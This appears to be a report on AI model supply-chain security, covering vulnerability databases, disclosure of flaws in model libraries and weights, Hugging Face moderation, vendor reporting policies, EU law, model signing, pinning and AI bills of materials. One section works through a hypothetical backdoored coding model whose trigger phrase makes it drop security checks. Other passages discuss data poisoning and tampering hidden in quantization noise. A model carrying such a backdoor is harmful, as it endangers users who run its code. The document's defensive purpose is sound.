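NIST will still complete records for flaws in some AI packages. The LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 qualifies because attackers have exploited it. NIST aims to complete such records within one business day of CISA listing the flaw, by which time attacks have already started. vLLM seems to fit the definition of critical software, since it answers requests over a network and uses a server's graphics processors directly. It is unclear how NIST would classify a library such as Diffusers, which people run on machines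 ranging from laptops to company servers.

Mistakes by CNAs may also last longer because fewer records get a second review. An analyst who examined the record for CVE-2026-4372, the configuration flaw in Transformers, might notice that it lists too many versions and narrow the range. With fewer of these reviews, more companies will have to rely on what the CNA wrote.

If the forecast of 70,135 new CVE records for 2026 is right and NIST works at last year's pace, NIST would complete about 60% of them. At the rate Maugeri found, about 1,100 of the new records would concern AI, and the true number may well be higher because people now use far more AI software. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum reported having to handle many more vulnerabilities, along with more duplicates and false reports. A few also mentioned supply-chain problems caused by immature AI libraries.

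Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the forum that this growth was not a catastrophe. He argued that the CVE list exists to give vulnerabilities names, and that only a small share need urgent action. That is reasonable for a company with staff who can decide which vulnerabilities matter, but less reassuring for the volunteers who maintain a small AI library, because they have to read every report to find out whether it is real.

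## Reporting a flaw in a model and getting it fixed

Before anyone can learn about a flaw from a database, somebody has to report it and somebody else has to deal with it. Software flaws are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds the flaw tells the developers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. This works fairly well for the libraries that load models, but badly for a backdoor in a model's weights, because there may be no patch to release and no way to reach the people who have copies.

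### A flaw in a loading library

CVE-2026-80047 is a fairly ordinary example. This flaw in Transformers left a repository's Python file on disk even if the user refused to run it. Prasanna Dabi found and reported it, according to CERT/CC's notice (Kemerer, 2026).

People can report flaws in Hugging Face's software by emailing its security team, and the company also has a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for valid reports. A coordinator such as CERT/CC is useful if the developer doesn't reply or if a flaw affects several companies. In this case, CERT/CC contacted Hugging Face. Anyone can suggest a fix to an open-source library, but only its maintainers can include it in an official release.

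Until publication, those involved keep the details private so that attackers can't use them. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not a fix exists, so a developer can't delay indefinitely. It disclosed this flaw 28 days after contacting Hugging Face, before there was a patch.

The fix is easy to define. Transformers should check for consent before it downloads or saves the file, as Kemerer recommends. The developers can test this by loading a repository with consent turned off and confirming that no file appears on disk, and the result should be the same every time.

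Until there is a fix, Kemerer advises users not to call the affected function, `load_custom_generate()`, on repositories they don't trust. They should also inspect or clear the folder where Transformers keeps downloaded code. Upgrading may not delete a file already there, so this second step would still be useful after a fix.

The notice has a CVE ID and a machine-readable version, so security tools can find affected installations. Disclosure can also be delayed until there is a fix, as it was with the Diffusers flaws.

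### A backdoor in a popular model

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker distributing backdoored weights, so the second report is hypothetical. Suppose a small company publishes a coding model on Hugging Face, and other people make 300 derivatives of it. A researcher finds that the model often omits a security check from its code when a request mentions a certain payment service.

The researcher first has to show that this is more than ordinary bad code. In 200 requests that mention the payment service, the model omits the check 24 times, or 12%. In 200 similar requests that don't mention it, the model does so twice. The difference is too large to be chance, but a developer who tries only ten requests that mention the service has a 28% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The report therefore needs to include the prompts, the results, the commit identifier, the chat template and the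 settings that control randomness in the model's output. The tests would not show whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model learned it by accident.

A researcher who finds a flaw should report it to the model's publisher, if they can find a contact address. Many models belong to accounts that show only a username, and the owner may have stopped using the account. If the publisher can't be reached, the researcher can report the flaw to the hub that hosts the model, which can take the model down but can't repair it. If a backdoor was added in a recent commit, the publisher can restore the earlier weights, but if it came from the training data, they have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

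Deciding how long to keep the trigger secret is hard because anyone who knows it can exploit every copy still in use, but owners of derivatives need it to test their own models. Library developers avoid most of this problem by publishing the details once users can install a fix. Releasing corrected weights doesn't change the copies people already have, so the trigger remains dangerous for as long as those copies are in use. The researcher could publish the affected commits and give the trigger only to owners of derivatives, but it would probably leak soon if 300 strangers had it.

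It is also hard to tell whether retraining has worked. If the new model makes no mistakes in 200 requests with the trigger, its true error rate on such requests could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is close to the 1% rate without the trigger, so the result would be encouraging, but it would be only weak evidence that similar phrases no longer set off the backdoor.

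The company can put a warning on the model's page and write to the owners of any derivatives it can identify. But someone who downloaded a compressed copy from another account six months ago has little reason to look at the original model's page or the copy's page.

### Reports and removals on Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository through the menu on its page opens a public discussion. The person reporting can choose an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other" as the reason, but there is no separate option for malware or a security flaw. A public report is useful when a model steals passwords, because it warns the next visitor, but it's a poor way to report a backdoor whose trigger is still secret.

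People can also report harmful content privately by emailing safety@huggingface.co, an address Hugging Face gave in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. That article was about sexual deepfakes, but the address appears to be for harmful content in general. Hugging Face removed some of the models that Transformer sent it and left others online.

Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* counted 565 public reports when the site had 774,384 model and dataset repositories, or about one for every 1,370. Community members, often the repositories' owners, closed most of the reports without help from staff. The count leaves out private reports, and many of the public ones were about missing labels for adult content and similar matters, so the figures are little help in judging how Hugging Face handles malware. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face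 said its policy was to encourage public discussion and intervene only when necessary.

Malware is a clearer case, because Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code" and makes it subject to immediate action, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The word "generate" could cover a model whose backdoor makes it write harmful commands, though the passage doesn't mention backdoors. The company can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts, and an owner who disagrees can complain, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

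Hugging Face has often acted quickly once a security company has confirmed malware. ReversingLabs reported the two nullifAI models on 20 January 2025, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that Hugging Face soon removed them and improved PickleScan. Owners can also get disabled content restored. After a private report about images in a Space, the Hugging Face employee no-mad told its owner what to change and offered to reinstate the Space afterwards (*Illegal or restricted content*).

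That message went to the owner. Hugging Face doesn't seem to notify people who have downloaded a model it later removes, and it doesn't mention doing so in its documentation on malware scanning and moderation. After the fake Privacy Filter came down in May 2026, HiddenLayer published advice for people who had run it, but they had to find the advice themselves or hear about it in the news.

Hugging Face could email members who had downloaded the model while logged in, but this would miss some users because people can download most models without an account. Its download software could also check a list of removed models and warn users, including those without accounts. Neither method would reach someone who got a copy from another site.

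Removing a model may not stop existing scripts from using it. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download* shows that, in an older version, the download function looks for a copy on the user's disk if the hub returns an error. A server that already has the files would probably keep loading the removed model, and its operator might mistake the error for a network problem.

Other people may also re-upload the model. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, many of which had been used to make pornography without consent. Users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Few people would preserve a model they knew had a backdoor, but many could share copies before anyone discovered the backdoor.

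### What AI companies agree to look at

A researcher who identifies the company behind a model may still not know how to report a flaw to it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for how to report vulnerabilities to each of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from nine product lists by the research firm Gartner and searched the companies' websites, bug bounty platforms and `security.txt` files, which websites use to publish security contacts.

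The researchers found a public channel for reporting flaws at 168 of the 264 companies (64%). About 40% of the 264 paid for reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers could find no public channel for the other 96.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Some of them don't accept reports about these vulnerabilities, because they mention AI only to exclude it. Tripadvisor did so in 2018, the earliest case the researchers found. Companies that don't mention AI may still accept such reports under their general rules. The code editor Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

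Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages from the policies and agreed closely. The full results show large differences between types of problem:

| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Flaws in the supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
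| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The backdoor in the coding model could count as data poisoning, which most of these policies accept, or as insecure output, which most exclude. The researcher would do better to describe the attack and the damage it could cause than to report that the model sometimes writes bad code. Five companies also exclude AI problems that testers can't reproduce consistently, which could rule out a backdoor that works 12% of the time. Two exclude problems they can't patch. A company could reasonably decline to pay a reward for such a problem, but it should still accept the report because it may need to withdraw the model.

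Companies that provide models did better than the rest. About 48% of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel. But the sample covers companies with products on Gartner's lists, not the individuals who publish most derivatives on a hub, so the share of model repositories with a private reporting channel is probably far below 64%.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model in their applications either forward flaw reports to that developer or tell researchers which model they use. This would help with the backdoor in the coding model if somebody first noticed it in a commercial product.

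### One report for several organisations

FLARE-AI is meant to let a researcher report an AI problem to many organisations at once. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, public databases and security organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which affects how urgently the recipient must act. None of the 12 was a model hub's own reporting system.

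The project builds on earlier proposals. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security to problems such as bias. Organisers tested the idea at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received a description of what a model was supposed to do, submitted statistical evidence when it fell short, and could take disputes to an independent panel. This suits a backdoor that works only some of the time, because the evidence is a measured rate rather than a single example. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers called for standard reports, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared system for distributing their findings.

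A reporter using FLARE-AI first states whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs reports about such material to specialist authorities, because sending the evidence can itself be a crime. For other problems, the reporter fills in six required fields and any optional ones. The system then suggests recipients and produces a file that their software can read. The reporter can download the file or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen developers, databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

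For the hypothetical coding model, this could save the researcher from filling in several forms, but it wouldn't identify the owners of the 300 derivatives. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. These are some of the hardest flaws to deal with in open-weight models.

One objection is that a new category of "AI flaw" isn't needed. Piao and colleagues write that many companies seem to consider an attack that leaks private data a vulnerability, whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt. Existing policies may well be enough for a backdoor that lets an attacker run commands. FLARE-AI's broader definition is more useful for harm that doesn't involve a security breach, such as a model that discriminates against job applicants.

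Sending an unfixed flaw to more organisations also increases the chance of a leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that stored reports would attract attackers, and say that FLARE-AI doesn't keep them centrally. But their technical appendix describes ways to retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store the reports. Security researchers they consulted also worried that many reports with slightly different prompts could overwhelm recipients.

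The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. This helped improve the form. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### When the law requires a report

FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so companies still have to meet their legal duties separately. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its timetable, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, while most other rules start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must inform a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

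- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these deadlines, because the law requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. Developers would therefore not have had to report most of the loader flaws researchers found in 2026.

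The act generally exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. It places lighter duties on stewards, which are organisations that provide long-term support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Their duty to report exploited flaws in software they help develop takes effect only in December 2027. Hugging Face gives Transformers away and sells related services, so it isn't obvious whether the company counts as a manufacturer or a steward.

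How the act applies to models is even less clear, because it defines software as computer code and doesn't mention weights. A company that sells a coding assistant in the EU would probably have to report an exploited backdoor in it, even if somebody else trained the model. An individual who shares a free model probably wouldn't have to. According to the act's introductory text, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it, so a hub isn't automatically responsible for what its members upload.

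The EU's AI Act has security rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must protect the model against attack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if the weights are public. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

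But the security rules offer little protection to people who download a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, focuses on preventing theft and tampering before release, and its security measures stop applying to a model's weights once the developer publishes them. A serious incident has to involve actual harm, such as a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a backdoor that a researcher finds before anyone uses it would not normally qualify.

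Most models on a hub are well below the threshold. People who fine-tune a larger model usually don't take on its developer's duties either, because Commission guidelines generally apply those duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training's computing power. Longpre and colleagues also mention Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care, not models on their own.

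The main US guidance on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents is voluntary. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can share this information with the government and one another. There seems to be no newer edition, and Longpre and colleagues still cited this one in 2026. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share such information. Congress let that law expire in September 2025 and later restored it only temporarily, so a company should check that the protections are in force before relying on them.

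## Signatures, pinned versions and bills of materials

NVIDIA argues that companies should use supply-chain security measures, not CVE IDs, to deal with tampered models. A signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since, and pinning keeps the user on one version. Both can stop an attack that nobody has reported yet. A bill of materials lists what a product contains, so it helps mainly after a warning.

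### How model signing works

OpenSSF's free tool for signing models reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). It can use Sigstore, a free service for signing software. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, explain how this works:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file.
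2. The tool puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary signing key and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary key. The publisher doesn't need the key again, so there is no permanent key to steal.
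5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log returns proof that it contains the entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof in a small file beside the model.
7. The user's software confirms that the signature is valid and comes from the expected account. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

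An attacker who has taken over the publisher's login can still sign a malicious model. The signature will appear in the public log, but the publisher will notice it only if they check the log regularly.

Publishers can sign models in the OpenSSF format with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or an ordinary pair of keys, according to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Without Sigstore, the user needs a trustworthy way to get the publisher's public key or certificate.

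The manifest should cover every file, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers an attacker who leaves the weights alone, changes the surrounding code and metadata, and uploads the bundle again. A signature that covers only the weights would still be valid. The checking software also has to reject files that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could add a file like `None.py` from the Diffusers attack without changing anything the publisher signed.

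*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check would catch changes made on a company's internal mirror or on the user's disk.

Checking a signature is quick for most models. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds on a large server. The 2,276-gigabyte Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, mainly because its files didn't fit in the server's memory. Users have to hash the files too, so checking takes about as long as signing.

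### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows who published a model, not that the model is harmless. Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on its fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and only users who knew to expect OpenAI's signature would have been protected. A signature also doesn't help if the real publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if an attacker controls the publisher's release process, as in the second LiteLLM attack, on 21 October 2026.

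Signing protects users from a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only if they check the signature and know whose it should be, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong. Signing would have helped users who do check after the July breach of Hugging Face, because they could have compared their models against the publishers' signatures without having recorded commit identifiers beforehand.

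### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A "Signed" badge marks these models. One is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and its signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, not that Meta did.

To check a model, the user installs OpenSSF's tool, downloads the model along with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a command. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same service as the model. Someone who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful user would keep an earlier copy of the certificate.

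NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums. This can detect a damaged download, but not a malicious file if the attacker has also replaced its checksum. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step for the user, and Transformers does not seem to check signatures when it loads a model either.

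Signing was rare on Hugging Face in the most recent figures. Members can sign their commits with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models used this feature. By comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion commits in a large archive of software projects. That study counted commits, not models, so the figures are only roughly comparable. It is unclear how many publishers other than NVIDIA use the newer OpenSSF signing format.

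Python's package index had a similar problem. It let developers upload signatures with their packages, but few did, and many of the signatures could not be verified. The index dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, the main index for Java packages, requires signatures. Publishers seem unlikely to sign in large numbers unless the hub requires it or handles most of the signing process for them.

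Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs make signing the default for model uploads and that the hubs themselves confirm the publisher's identity, which would be convenient because the publisher has already logged in. But if a hub identified publishers only by account name, someone who registered an abandoned name could produce a signature that looked like the previous owner's. To prevent this, the hub would need to give each account a permanent identifier or stop people from reusing names.

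### Why signatures rarely cover compressed copies

Many people run a GGUF copy made by someone other than the model's developer, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the file they use. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove the copy is faithful to the original. To prove that, someone has to compress the original again and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for the information needed to do this in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded all of it. None described how the uploader had built the conversion program, and only 19 model cards gave its version.

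A score of zero was almost inevitable, because GGUF has no field for details of the build. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this, and they also tried to recreate published files from four Qwen repositories. With only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common four-bit format. They then supplied two missing details:

- **A compiler setting:** This controls whether the program may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step. The combined step rounds once instead of twice, and the tiny difference can change the compressed numbers.
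- **The compression used for each tensor:** For some models, the uploader had used a different mix of methods from the standard one.

With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an x86 computer (Intel or AMD) and five of eight on an Arm computer. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same file on every platform they tested and increased perplexity by only 0.06%. llama.cpp does not use this setting by default. Changing the default would make checking much easier, but uploaders would also have to publish the calibration data used for compression, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate it.

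If a user accepts small differences instead of requiring an exact match, an attacker could hide changes among them. In the researchers' tests, ordinary rounding differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a more carefully targeted edit also avoided detection. An exact match also cannot show whether the original model was designed to misbehave after compression.

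### Pinning a model to a commit

A user who pins a model to one commit keeps requesting the same files even if an attacker later steals the owner's access token and uploads malicious ones. Pinning also protects against the race condition in Diffusers and the takeover of an abandoned account name.

A pin doesn't make the chosen commit safe. A user who pins a model that already contains a payload or a backdoor will get the same harmful files every time. The files can also fetch something new when they run, as the fake Privacy Filter did. A pin also relies on the hub to send the right files for that commit. A compromised hub could send different files, and the user would notice only if their software recalculated the hashes.

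A model needs more than one pin if it is an adapter that loads a base model, or if its Python code is in another repository. Transformers has a separate `code_revision` setting for that code. A user who pins only the weights could still get new code if the code repository changes.

The main drawback of pinning is that the user misses later fixes. Suppose a company pins a coding model on 3 March. On 12 March, the publisher discovers that someone added a backdoor in February and restores the clean weights the same day. Users who load the newest version get the fix the next time they download the model, but the company keeps using the backdoored version until somebody changes the pin.

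A company that pins model versions needs to check for new commits and decide when to move to them. A reviewer can read changes to configuration files, templates and Python code, but not changes to billions of weights, so for those the company has to rely on the publisher's explanation and its own tests.

Pinning a package to one version can keep out malicious updates, but it also keeps out security fixes. Pinning Trivy would probably have kept the malicious version out of LiteLLM's build system in March 2026. But a company that had pinned vLLM 0.14.0 would have missed the fix for a flaw that malicious videos could exploit. Pinned packages are easier to manage than pinned models, because the company can learn from advisories when to upgrade.

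### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and developers have extended both to cover models and datasets. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a third format that also records how the parts of an AI system depend on one another. They compare the three as follows:

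| Format | What it can list | How it connects to a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | Software, models and datasets, with licences and checksums | Links a file or package to a CVE ID |
| CycloneDX | Software, models and datasets, with hashes and outside references | Attaches details of a vulnerability to a component |
| TAIBOM | Training data, training code, weights, settings and the code that runs the model, all with signed hashes | Follows the links from a flawed component to the models that depend on it |

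Safronov and colleagues say that SPDX and CycloneDX cannot prove that a component has stayed the same since someone listed it. Sharif makes a similar criticism in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. But Safronov and colleagues also say that both formats can store checksums or hashes. If a publisher signed a CycloneDX file that contained them, users could detect many changes without a new format.

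In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues describe how they extended SPDX. They compared the extended format with regulations and six industry uses, interviewed practitioners and tried it in a case study. This is good evidence that the format has useful fields, but not that publishers will fill them in.

### Connecting a model to an advisory

A bill of materials works best for finding flaws in the software that runs a model. For example, if a company's inventory shows that its image classifier runs on PyTorch 2.5.1, a tool can match that version to the 2025 advisory on PyTorch's restricted mode and identify the server that needs an update.

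TAIBOM would also warn about models trained with a flawed version of PyTorch. Most of those warnings would probably be unnecessary, because the flaw doesn't damage the weights unless an attacker exploited it during training.

Tracing training data could be more useful. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed using bills of materials to warn people about models built on a faulty data source. If researchers found poisoned documents in a popular dataset, they could look up which models had used it. They would still have to test each model for a backdoor, since the poisoning might not have worked.

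The inventory could contain a malicious model's package URL, including the commit, and a tool could compare this with an advisory that used the same URL. The main obstacle is the lack of such advisories, because OSV does not yet accept Hugging Face as an ecosystem.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of this information is available on Hugging Face. They used an automatic tool to create CycloneDX files for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100.

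| Information | Share of files that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |

The score is a poor indicator of security because the fields most useful for matching an advisory were always present, while many of the missing ones concerned subjects such as energy use. Erfan and colleagues' list of fields also omits the base model and a hash for each file, which would help to trace a backdoor into other models. The tool may also have missed information that was present. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because model cards commonly include one.

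The study shows that a company could make a basic inventory of its Hugging Face models without waiting for the publishers to supply a bill of materials. The researchers created these files themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers supply them.

### Which controls work against which attacks

The table applies when the user checks signatures against the publisher they expected and pins versions released before the attack. "Prevents" means the attack fails. "Reveals" means the control can expose the attack, but someone has to notice and act.

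| Attack | Safe format (safetensors) | Model signature | Pinning | Scanning | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in a model file | Prevents, if the user loads no other format | Reveals changes by an outsider | Prevents later changes | Often reveals | Reveals who has the file, after a warning |
| Malicious code in a repository | Does nothing | Reveals changes by an outsider | Prevents later changes, but not new downloads by the code | Sometimes reveals | Reveals who has the code, after a warning |
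| Backdoored weights | Does nothing | Reveals changes made after signing | Prevents later changes | Rarely reveals | Reveals some affected models, after a warning |
| Fake name | Does nothing about the name | Reveals the wrong publisher | Does nothing | Reveals only harmful contents | Reveals the wrong account, if someone checks |
| Taken-over name | Does nothing about the name | Reveals the new owner, unless the signature relies only on the account name | Prevents | Reveals only harmful contents | Reveals the change, if it records the commit |
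| Compromised package | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents, if the user pins the package | Model scanners do nothing | Reveals who has the package, after a warning |
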